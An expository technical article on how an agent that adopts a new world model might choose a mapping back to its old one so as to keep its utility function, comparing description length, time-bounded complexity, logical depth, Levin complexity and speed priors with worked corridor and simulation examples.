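# Speed priors and computational cost in choosing translations between world models

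## What is a bridge between world models, and why choose the shortest one?

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states and rules an agent uses to predict what it will observe. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, which researchers commonly write as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the model, higher for states the agent should bring about. If the agent replaces its model with a more accurate one, the utility function no longer applies, because it is defined on the old model's states. The agent then needs a bridge, a map from each state of the new model to a state of the old one, so that it can use the old numbers again. Many bridges may fit the evidence equally well. The usual choice among them is the one with the shortest description, but the choice could also take into account the time or circuitry needed to evaluate each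 bridge.

*Ontology identification*, an article on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem using a machine meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Its programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics. They define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the machine's model, every atom is a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the 6s whose list holds exactly four other 6s. Then the machine learns that atoms have parts, and its better model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing of type 6.

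The obvious repair is to treat any nucleus with six protons as one of the old model's carbon atoms and keep counting. Without a repair like this, an agent that can only consider atomic universes would explain its nuclear experiments by supposing that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. But even the obvious repair settles whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, a question the programmers never considered. Carbon-14 has six protons and two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, so the six-proton bridge includes it, while a bridge that also required six neutrons would exclude it.

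### De Blanc's method

The first detailed proposal discussed here for building a bridge comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He rejects defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, which would avoid the problem because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. He argues that the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and that an input signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

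His models have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A sensor matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

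Write φ for the bridge and U for the old utility function. The translated utility function is U∘φ: apply the bridge first, then read off the old utility. The map has to run from new to old because the utilities belong to the old states, and every new state needs a value. De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so that it returns a probability distribution over old states instead of a single one. The translated utility of a new state s is then an average,

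(U∘φ)(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) · U(r),

where r runs over the old states and φ(r | s) is the probability that the bridge gives to r.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from labels, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. He therefore looks for two maps at once, φ from the new model to the old and φ⁻¹ from the old to the new, though φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse. A good pair lets either model simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the resulting state back. This should come close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should match too.

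"Close" needs a measure, and de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i)).

With logarithms to base 2, this is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes drawn from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero when P and Q are the same, and infinite when Q gives zero probability to something that P allows. If P is certain of an outcome to which Q gives probability one half, the divergence is 1 bit. De Blanc adds up the divergences over the columns of each matrix and chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

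Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula as printed has an extra factor in each sensor term, which the sizes of the matrices rule out; the version above follows his description in words.)

His test case is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four places in a row. It can step left or right, a step into the wall leaves it where it is, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements, and it stopped at several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave this bridge, in which each column shows where one new place goes:

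| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ maps the ends to the ends and splits the extra middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. Since U is 1 at old place 4 and 0 elsewhere, U∘φ is 1 at new place 5 and 0 elsewhere. The agent should still stand at the right end, which de Blanc takes to be the intuitive answer. The split doesn't affect the result here because both old middle places have utility 0. If the goal had been old place 3, the translated utility would have been 1 at new place 4 and 0.496 at new place 3, so the agent would have valued the centre of the corridor about half as much as the goal.

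The fit is far from perfect. In the new model, stepping left from place 3 always takes the agent to place 2. With de Blanc's numbers, going through the old model gives new place 2 a probability of 0.496 × 0.715, or about 0.35, where 0.715 is the chance that φ⁻¹ takes old place 2 to new place 2. That column alone adds about 1.5 bits to the total. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of most places, but new place 3 returns to itself with probability only 0.276, because a round trip through the old model's four states cannot keep all five new places distinct.

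De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and he leaves continuous models and time steps of different sizes to others. In an online discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the measure should be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when P and Q are swapped. Another thought it was too early to look for specific algorithms because choosing an ontology involves so many philosophical problems.

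### Two perfect fits

A better search algorithm would find better optima, but several bridges could still tie for the best fit. For example, an agent might be in a corridor with four places, numbered 1 to 4, where it sees only "end" or "middle" and its one action is a random step, left or right with equal probability. The new model has the same structure, but its places are labeled a, b, c and d. The identity bridge maps a, b, c, d to 1, 2, 3, 4, and the mirror image maps them to 4, 3, 2, 1. Reversing the corridor doesn't change the transition probabilities, because a random step has no preferred direction, or the sensor readings, because the two ends look alike. Every term in de Blanc's sum is therefore zero for both bridges, and the sum cannot be lower than zero.

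The goal is still to stand at place 4, so the agent should want to be at d under the identity and at a under the mirror image. Adding a second action, standing still, gives the agent a choice but doesn't break the tie between the two bridges. If the agent believes it is at d, standing still is right under the identity and wrong under the mirror image. More observation can't break the tie, because both bridges already account for everything the agent could ever see.

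De Blanc's own corridor does not have this tie, because his agent can tell left from right. But in general, if the old model has a symmetry σ, a rearrangement of its states that changes no transition or sensor probability, then φ followed by σ fits as well as φ alone. The translation is well defined only if σ also leaves the utilities unchanged. The tie is unavoidable within de Blanc's method because he requires that labels not matter, and only labels distinguish place 1 from place 4 in a corridor with such a symmetry.

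Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when the data alone guarantee a translation. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Given the value of either agent's hidden variable, the observations are independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when each observation alone determines her variable. The condition is necessary because Bob might use either observation itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be computable from each. Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium, where any one of several well-separated chunks reveals the temperature of them all. The theorem also holds approximately, with some bits of uncertainty left over.

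If Alice has the old model and Bob the new one, the function from his variable to hers is a bridge, and the observations determine it. In the mirrored corridor, the observations don't determine the bridge for an agent that starts with no information about its position, because it can't tell the two ends apart from any series of "end" and "middle" readings. Goals about temperature may therefore carry over safely, while goals about the corridor's right-hand end do not. When several bridges fit the data equally well, choosing between them requires a criterion other than fit.

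### Description length

The usual criterion proposed for choosing between bridges is simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the economist John Harsanyi for the common view that, other things being equal, scientists should prefer the simpler theory. It also quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who warned that this principle, Occam's razor, can be dangerous in biology. Applying the principle to bridges requires a numerical measure of simplicity. One such measure is the description length K(φ) of a bridge φ, also called its Kolmogorov complexity. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes φ on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of a string of a million 1s, whose description length is about that of the number 1,000,000, because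 a program needs only that number and a short loop to print the string. No algorithm can compute K in every case, because some of the shorter programs it would have to try run forever and no general test identifies them. But the length of any program that computes φ is an upper limit on K(φ).

A long bridge looks contrived because it has room for the desired answer to be put in by hand. The extreme case comes up in philosophers' arguments about whether a rock could implement a computer program. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, another online essay, points out that even a list of consecutive integers can "implement" any computation through a mapping that just lists the steps, with step 1 going to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2, and so on. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) proposes ranking such interpretations by their Kolmogorov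 complexity. In Millhouse's account, an interpretation includes a map from the states of a physical system to the states of an abstract machine, and it must also get right what the machine would have done on other inputs. If the physical system is replaced with a new world model and the abstract machine with an old one, his criterion becomes the rule of choosing the shortest bridge.

A counting argument makes the suspicion of long bridges more precise. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits. If each wrong bridge has an even chance of passing each of m independent checks against the evidence, the probability that at least one wrong bridge shorter than k bits passes them all is below 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ. For bridges under 50 bits and 100 checks, this is less than one in 10¹⁵. A lookup table from 1,000 new states to 100 old ones takes about 6,600 bits, and someone can make it pass any 100 checks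 by filling in the entries after seeing the evidence. Exceptions also lengthen a bridge, since one that follows a simple rule everywhere except at one typical state out of 2⁴⁰ needs about 40 more bits just to specify that state.

This is a good argument against bridges that fit by accident, but it doesn't rule out the mirror image in the corridor, which fits because of a symmetry. The mirror image passes every check and is about as short as the identity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows the same weakness in inferring what people want from what they do. The paper splits a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Someone who wants R and plans normally behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite of R and plans backwards.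 Describing the second person takes only two extra negations, so description length can't be used to distinguish R from its negative. The paper concludes that one has to add assumptions about what people value, and that these can't come from observation.

In the corridor, the shortest-description rule would probably choose the identity, since "return the input" is a little shorter than "return 5 minus the input". But that advantage depends on how the places are numbered. If the new model numbers its places from the other end, the mirror image becomes the bridge that returns its input unchanged.

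The choice of machine matters in a similar way, within limits set by the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines V and W there is a constant c such that, for every map φ,

|K_V(φ) − K_W(φ)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for W that runs on V. Placing this interpreter in front of any program for W turns it into a program for V, so K_V exceeds K_W by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with V and W exchanged. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, so it does not depend on φ.

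A change of machine can lengthen one bridge by up to c bits and shorten another by up to c bits, so the ranking of two bridges is safe only if their lengths differ by more than 2c. A table of thousands of bits and a rule of fifty may differ by enough, but the identity and the mirror image, a few bits apart, do not. The theorem also puts no upper limit on c. As Mindermann and Armstrong point out, one can design a language in which a favoured answer has the one-symbol description "0" and all its competitors have extremely long descriptions, and which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, objects more broadly that simplicity is a property of form and generalisation a property of function, so any link between them depends on interpretation.

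### Maps and programs

K is a property of a map, although its definition refers to programs. A map is a set of pairs, each matching a new state with its old state or with a distribution over old states. A program is one procedure for producing those pairs, and every computable map has many. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives the example of sorting a list of numbers in ascending order, which is a single function that many different programs compute. The essay also proposes that having many programs is itself a kind of simplicity, which K doesn't measure because it depends only on the shortest program. In the corridor, one program for the mirror image subtracts the input from 5, and another looks up the answer in a four-entry table. Both compute the same bridge, so they give the same translated utility function, and the agent wants the same things whichever one it runs.

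Programs that compute the same bridge may take different numbers of steps. Running time is a property of a program on a particular input, and the bridge itself is only a set of pairs. To penalize a bridge for time as well as length, we therefore have to score each program that computes it and give the bridge the best program's score. That program may not be the shortest.

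## Why can a short bridge be slow and a fast bridge long?

Storing a bridge's answers can make its program longer but faster than computing each answer when it is needed. Suppose each state of a new model is a string of 20 bits that fixes the starting conditions of a simulated material, and the old model has two states, solid and liquid. The bridge maps each string to the material's eventual state. One program for this bridge is a lookup table with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 one-bit entries, and finding an entry takes about 20 steps, one for each bit of the address. Another program, 300 bits long, runs the new model's physics forward for a billion steps and reads off the result. The table is about 3,500 times as long as this program and 50 million times as fast.

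The simulation program keeps K(φ) to at most 300 bits, but bridges with such short programs are rare. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ maps from the 20-bit strings to two old states and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than a million bits, so fewer than one map in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ has a program that short. For nearly every map, the table is close to the shortest program, so length and speed don't conflict. They conflict when a bridge has a regularity that takes a long computation to exploit.

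### Description length under a time limit

The time-bounded description length of a bridge is the length of the shortest program that finishes within t steps:

Kᵗ(φ) = min { |p| : for every state s, program p outputs φ(s) within t steps },

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The same program has to work for every state. Otherwise "print solid" or "print liquid" would be enough for each state taken separately. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the matching definition for a single string x computed from a string y, where the program receives y free of charge. For a bridge, the free input is the new model's state.

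Kᵗ cannot rise as t grows, because a program that meets a tight limit also meets a loose one. Suppose there is a third program for the solid-or-liquid bridge, 5,000 bits long, which uses shortcut rules about how crystals grow and takes 100,000 steps. If no shorter program meets any of these limits, Kᵗ falls like this:

| Limit t, in steps per state | Shortest program that meets it | Kᵗ(φ), in bits |
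|---|---|---|
| 30 | lookup table | about 1,049,000 |
| 100,000 | shortcut rules | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | full simulation | 300 |

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, describe the same descent for strings. When the time limit is short, the shortest program that finishes may be one that simply prints the string. As the limit grows, the length of the shortest program falls to the ordinary description length. Andrey Kolmogorov had pointed out in his first paper on the subject that his measure ignores the effort of running the program. He expected some objects to have short programs that all take unrealistically long to run. He planned a paper on how description length depends on the time allowed, but never published it.

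A time limit also makes the measure computable in principle. One can take every program no longer than the table, run it for t steps, and keep the shortest that gives all the right answers, although for this bridge that would mean trying more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs.

On the other hand, the result depends more heavily on the choice of machine. For ordinary description length, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of bits. Vereshchagin and Shen show that with a time limit it may also change the number of steps, by a polynomial q:

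K_V^q(t)(φ) ≤ K_W^t(φ) + c,

where V is a suitably efficient universal machine, W is any other machine, and q(t) is the new time limit. (The survey prints the inequality with the two machines exchanged, but its proof supports this order.) Moving from a machine with several tapes to one with a single tape may square the running time, so the 100,000 steps of the shortcut program could become 10 billion. The lookup table is fast only on a machine that can jump straight to an address. A machine with a single tape might have to move past a million entries to reach the right one.

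Someone also has to choose t. Levin complexity avoids this choice by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett (not the Bennett who doubts the link between simplicity and generalisation) proposed logical depth, a measure of how long an object's short descriptions take to produce it. Vereshchagin and Shen quote his example of an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating. The lookup table saves the agent work in the same way.

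The simplest definition would be the running time of the shortest program, but a small change of machine can make a different program the shortest. Bennett therefore considered the least running time among programs at most s bits longer than the shortest. This gives the same curve as Kᵗ with the axes exchanged: Kᵗ fixes the time and asks for the length, while depth fixes the extra length and asks for the time. He then objected that many slightly longer programs should together count for as much as one short program. In the version that Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, recommends, a computer runs a program typed at random. Let P(x) be the probability that it prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

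Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

With b = 10, more than 1,023 in 1,024 of the random runs that produce x take longer than t steps.

The solid-or-liquid bridge can be written as a string of 1,048,576 answers, one for each state. The 300-bit program takes about 10¹⁵ steps to produce the whole string. Much faster programs exist, but the shortest of them has 5,000 bits, so a random typist is 2⁴⁷⁰⁰ times less likely to type it than the 300-bit program. If there are no other short programs, the string is about 10¹⁵ steps deep, with about 4,700 bits of confidence.

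A random string is shallow because a program that prints it verbatim is about as short as any other program that produces it. A string of zeros is also shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. Bennett suggests that the second million digits of pi may be deep, though nobody has proved it.

Depth can also change abruptly. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, use a version in which b is the number of bits by which the program could still be compressed. They construct an infinite sequence of strings whose depth, for suitable values of b, grows faster than any computable function. Increasing each b by 1 makes the depth computable. The running times of the shortest programs for these strings also grow faster than any computable function. So an agent that always takes the shortest bridge has no useful limit on how long it may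 have to wait for an answer, and the wait may be so long because the agent insists on saving the last bit.

### What counts as a step

So far, t has been the time for one evaluation on the slowest state. Other equally natural ways of counting can reverse which of two bridges is faster. Suppose two bridges for the diamond-making machine fit equally well and each has a shortest program of 400 bits. The program for bridge A takes 1,000 steps on every state. The program for bridge B first takes 1,000,000 steps to build an index. After that it takes 10 steps on 99% of states and 50,000 on the rest, where it has to work out which protons belong to which nucleus. If the new model has already grouped the protons for its own predictions, B can read the grouping and finish those states in 100 steps.

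| What counts | A, in steps | B, in steps | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest state, without set-up | 1,000 | 50,000 | A |
| Average state, without set-up | 1,000 | 510 | B |
| One average evaluation, with set-up | 1,000 | 1,000,510 | A |
| 10,000 average evaluations, with set-up | 10,000,000 | 6,099,000 | B |
| Slowest state, without set-up, reading the model's grouping | 1,000 | 100 | B |

An agent that compares 10,000 plans needs the translated utility of at least one outcome for each, which is a reason to count many evaluations when the bridge is used for planning. B's total is lower than A's from the 2,041st evaluation onward, assuming that 1% of the states are slow. If the plans lead to unusual states and 10% of them are slow, B averages 5,009 steps and A's total is lower however many plans the agent compares. An average over past observations may therefore be a poor estimate of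 how much computation planning takes.

A time penalty that ignores set-up has almost no effect on which bridge is chosen. A program of perhaps 350 bits could run the billion-step simulation on all 2²⁰ starting conditions, store the answers in memory, and then look up each one in about 20 steps. If set-up time isn't counted, this program is as fast as the table and nearly as short as the simulation. The same method works for any computable bridge with finitely many states, so the choice again depends almost entirely on description length. The computer still has to carry out the 10¹⁵ set-up steps and store a million answers. For states of 300 bits, the table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

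According to Bennett's "slow growth law", a quick process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. The long computation behind a deep bridge must therefore take place during an earlier set-up, during each new evaluation, or in work that the new model has already done.

There is a good case for letting the bridge use the model's intermediate results, because the agent has to run the model to make predictions anyway, and reading a result already in memory takes little extra computation. But how much computation the bridge needs then depends on how the model computes as well as on what it predicts. Two programs for the same world model might produce different intermediate results, and the bridge that needs the least computation for one might need a lot for the other. The same choice arises when a second model answers questions from a learned predictor's internal state.

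### Observers with limited computation

Kᵗ requires every answer to be right, whereas an agent short of time might accept a bridge that is usually right. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, provide a way to price the errors. They consider programs P that assign probabilities to data X and finish within a time limit T, and define

MDL_T(X) = min { |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] },

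where E is the average over the possible data. |P| is the cost of describing the program, and the other term is the average cost of recording what it fails to predict. For the program with the lowest total, they call |P| the epiplexity of the data and the remaining cost its time-bounded entropy. They also define a conditional version, in which P predicts one variable from another. This suits a bridge, with the new state as input and a probability for each old state as output, as in de Blanc's stochastic maps.

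Suppose the 5,000-bit shortcut program were right on 99% of states and reported 99% confidence. Correcting its errors over all 2²⁰ states would take about 84,700 bits, for a total of about 89,700. With a budget of less than a billion steps per state, that is much shorter than the million-bit table. With enough time to run the full simulation, the 300-bit program is shorter still.

Finzi and colleagues observed such a switch when they trained neural networks to predict the later states of a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that change according to their own value and their two neighbours'. The update rule, rule 54, is simple but produces moving patterns that collide. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while "looped" networks wrote out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct networks did better. Their estimated program length grew with more computation,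 probably because they were learning more rules about the patterns and their collisions. Past a threshold, the looped networks suddenly became better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the looped networks had found the short, brute-force solution. They regard such a drop as uncommon, and expect that for natural data more computation usually leads a model to learn more structure.

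Their work also bears on de Blanc's method, which looks for a map in each direction. Without a time limit, a one-to-one function and its inverse have nearly the same description length, because a program can invert the function by trying every input. If translating a 20-bit old state into the new model takes 1,000 steps, translating one back by this search takes up to about a billion. With a time limit, a short program for the function does not guarantee one for its inverse. Finzi and colleagues tested this with eight steps of another automaton, rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to invert. Their network predicted as well as possible in the forward direction but not in reverse. An agent could therefore have a fast map from its old model to its new one and still lack a fast bridge, because translating its utilities requires the map from new to old.

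Cryptography provides a sharper case, the pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random. Each string has a low Kᵗ because the generator and the seed form a short, fast program. But Finzi and colleagues prove that the strings have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy for an efficient observer without the seed. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) reports a similar gap in quantum information theory, where computationally limited observers may be unable to compress states whose ordinary entropy is negligible. Similarly, a low Kᵗ guarantees that a short, fast bridge exists but doesn't help the agent find it.

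Finzi and colleagues set a single limit on the time for finding a model and making predictions with it, whereas an earlier measure, V-entropy, limits only the prediction time. They estimate that training a network with N parameters on D tokens, or units of data, takes about 6ND operations, and that running it on M tokens takes about 2NM. Training on D tokens therefore takes as many operations as running the finished network on 3D tokens. For a learned bridge, training is the set-up, and it accounts for most of the computation until the agent has made a great many evaluations.

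The measure is hard to use for choosing a bridge because it takes the data as given. It can evaluate a bridge once the correct pairs of new and old states are known, but the agent has to decide which pairs are correct. The measure is also hard to apply during training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that existing ways of estimating epiplexity don't naturally provide a signal that takes little enough compute to calculate on each batch of training examples.

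## How do Levin complexity and speed priors combine length and time?

Choosing the shortest bridge that runs within a time limit requires someone to set the limit. The computer scientist Leonid Levin removed this requirement in the 1970s, while looking for the fastest general way to solve problems whose solutions are easy to check. His universal search runs every program at once and gives shorter programs more of the computer's time. The time the search takes to finish running a program depends on both the program's length and its running time, and the logarithm of that total time is the program's Levin complexity score.

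### Levin's universal search

The search gives program p a share 2^−|p| of all the steps. If no program is the beginning of another, which a suitable encoding ensures, these shares add up to at most 1. A program that needs t(p) steps on its own then finishes after about

2^|p| · t(p)

steps of the whole search, and the logarithm of this number is |p| + log t(p).

For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps gets one in every 1,024 of the search's steps, so it finishes after about 1,024,000 steps in total. A 15-bit program that needs only 20 steps gets one in every 32,768 and finishes after about 655,000. Their scores (length in bits plus log₂ of running time) are 20.0 and 19.3, so the longer program finishes first. Adding one bit to a program's length halves its share of the steps and so doubles its wait. Doubling its running time also doubles the wait, so the search treats each doubling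 of running time as equivalent to one more bit of length.

An ordinary computer can carry out the search in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits from the beginning for 2^(i−|p|) steps. Program p first finishes in phase |p| + log t(p), rounded up. Because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, repeating the earlier work roughly doubles the total time.

*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026), a reissue of a 1984 paper, defines the complexity Kt(x|y) as the minimum of |p| + log t over programs p that turn y into x in time t. (Levin uses natural logarithms, which changes the units.) He shows that everything of complexity n can be listed in time exponential in n, and that testing possible solutions in order of increasing Kt, instead of increasing length, is as fast as any other search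 method up to a constant factor. But if the best method is a 300-bit program, its share of the time is 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the guarantee allows the search to take about 10⁹⁰ times as long as running that program directly.

The search also needs a test, since most programs print nonsense. An agent looking for a bridge could test whether each candidate preserves the transition and sensor probabilities. The search would then find a bridge that passes and has nearly the lowest score, though it would stop at a corridor's mirror image if it tested that before the identity.

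*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) considers Levin's guarantee with a large language model in place of a universal machine. Such a model can represent a probability distribution q over programs. If q(p) replaced the share 2^−|p|, the wait for program p would be about t(p)/q(p) steps. The "length" in the score would then be log 1/q(p), so which bridges count as short would depend on the model's training.

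### The Levin complexity of a bridge

For a bridge φ, with t(p) as the running time on the slowest state, the definition becomes

Kt(φ) = min { |p| + log t(p) : program p computes φ }.

The t in Kt is part of the name and not a time limit, unlike the superscript in Kᵗ. The two measures are related by

Kt(φ) = minₜ { Kᵗ(φ) + log t },

which picks one point on the curve of length against time. The three programs that predict whether a simulated material ends up solid or liquid score as follows:

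| Program | Length, in bits | log t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup table | about 1,049,000 | 4 | about 1,049,000 |
| shortcut rules | 5,000 | 17 | 5,017 |
| full simulation | 300 | 30 | 330 |

The simulation has by far the lowest score, although it takes a billion steps for each state. The shortcut rules are 10,000 times as fast, which makes up for only 13 of the 4,700 extra bits.

Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once the agent knows one program with score s, any better program must be shorter than s bits and finish in fewer than 2^s steps, which leaves finitely many runs to check. A starting value is always available for a finite bridge, because one can write out its table. For a single string w, *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives the limits

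log |w| ≤ Kt(w) ≤ |w| + log |w| + c.

A program needs |w| steps just to print w, and it can always do so by containing a copy of w.

The same paper shows that the Kt of running one program after another is at most the sum of their Kt values, plus a logarithmic term for marking where the first program ends. Applying a utility function U after a bridge φ therefore has a Kt at most slightly above Kt(φ) + Kt(U). It may be much lower, because the agent may not need every detail of the bridge. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent only has to recognise the right-hand end to know the utility of a place. Ranking bridges by their own Kt can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the Kt of the translated utility function.

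Kt includes only the logarithm of running time, so it is less sensitive than Kᵗ to how steps are counted. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, an efficient universal machine running another machine's program may take longer by a factor of order log t. For a program with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, this adds about 7 bits to Kt, besides the fixed length of the interpreter. Counting n evaluations instead of one adds log n bits to every program that has no set-up, so the ranking among those programs stays the same.

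### Schmidhuber's speed prior

A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses or data before any evidence comes in. Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior for predicting sequences of bits. He imagined feeding coin flips to a universal machine that prints its output one bit at a time and can't erase it. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the chance that the machine prints something starting with x:

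M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where the sum runs over all programs p that print x and possibly more. Short programs contribute most, but running time has no effect, and no algorithm can compute M.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a prior that also depends on time. He starts from the requirement that everything that cannot be computed within time t should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. He meant the prior as a distribution over possible histories of the universe, but the mathematics applies to any sequence. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) presented the idea separately as a measure of simplicity.

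His construction begins with an algorithm called FAST, which carries out the phases of Levin's search but doesn't test the outputs. Each phase takes about twice as long as the last, so he gives it half the weight:

S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ Σ 2^−|p|,

where the inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant that divides each program's weight in M by its running time:

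S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x) = Σ 2^−(|p| + log t(p, x)).

Here t(p, x) is the time program p takes to print x. Each program's weight is 2 raised to the negative of its Levin score, so a program whose score is 10 bits lower has 1,024 times the weight.

S_Fast appears to make the same trade, because it uses Levin's phases, but Filan and colleagues show that up to a constant factor

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^−2|p| / t(p, x).

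To see why, take a program that first finishes in phase i. It also finishes in every later phase, so its total contribution is

2^−|p| · (2⁻ⁱ + 2⁻ⁱ⁻¹ + …) = 2^−|p| · 2 · 2⁻ⁱ.

Since i is |p| + log t rounded up, 2⁻ⁱ is about 2^−|p| / t. Length therefore reduces a program's weight twice, because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also has a smaller explicit weight 2^−|p|. S_Kt has a similar formula in terms of phases, but it counts every program that finishes in a given phase equally.

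Schmidhuber also describes a random procedure, called GUESS, that draws strings from his prior. It tosses a coin until heads comes up and, if this takes i tosses, sets a limit of 2ⁱ steps. It then runs the machine, and whenever the machine needs another bit of program, GUESS chooses the bit by tossing the coin and halves the time limit. Each particular bit has probability one half, and because reading it halves the limit, the program can only finish if the initial limit was twice as large, which is again half as likely. Each extra bit of program therefore divides the probability by four, and each doubling of running time divides it by two.

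Schmidhuber had earlier used almost the same procedure, with a limit on running time, to search for the weights of a neural network from a few training examples. He reports that on several toy problems the networks it found generalised far better than those trained by traditional methods. This is some evidence for favouring short, fast programs, but the problems were small and the results don't separate the effect of speed from that of length.

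Baez and Stay (2010), in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, place such measures on a continuum. With logarithms to base 2, their family of weights for a program includes

2^−(a|p| + b log t),

where a is the price of a bit of length and b the price of a doubling of time. K corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, Kt to a = 1 and b = 1, and S_Fast to a = 2 and b = 1. When ranking programs, only the ratio b/a matters. It is 0 for K, ½ for S_Fast and 1 for Kt, so S_Fast, despite its name, gives time less importance relative to length than Kt does.

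Baez and Stay show that, for any computable a of at least 1, the sum of all the weights is uncomputable when b = 0, which ignores running time, and computable when b is any positive computable number. A positive b makes the sum computable because the programs still running after T steps can add at most 1/Tᵇ in total, so one can stop once this bound is small enough, without knowing which of them would halt. Baez and Stay describe the thermodynamic analogy behind the family as suggestive and its choice of quantities as somewhat arbitrary. The family doesn't determine how heavily running time should count.

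### How well the priors predict

Filan and colleagues proved the first general guarantees for prediction with a speed prior. Earlier bounds for S_Fast covered only data drawn from a similar prior. In their setting, an unknown distribution μ generates a sequence of bits. At each step the predictor sees the bits so far, guesses the next one and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. If L_μ is the expected total loss over n steps of a predictor that knows μ, and L_S is that of a predictor using S_Kt, then

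L_S − L_μ ≤ 2Dₙ + 2√(L_μ · Dₙ),

where Dₙ grows no faster than a constant times log n. Dₙ is the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)), a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the prior in natural units.

The theorem requires μ to be "estimable in polynomial time". This means that μ is never more than a constant multiple of some other distribution, whose probabilities a program can calculate exactly in time polynomial in the length of the string. The other distribution's probabilities may add up to less than 1.

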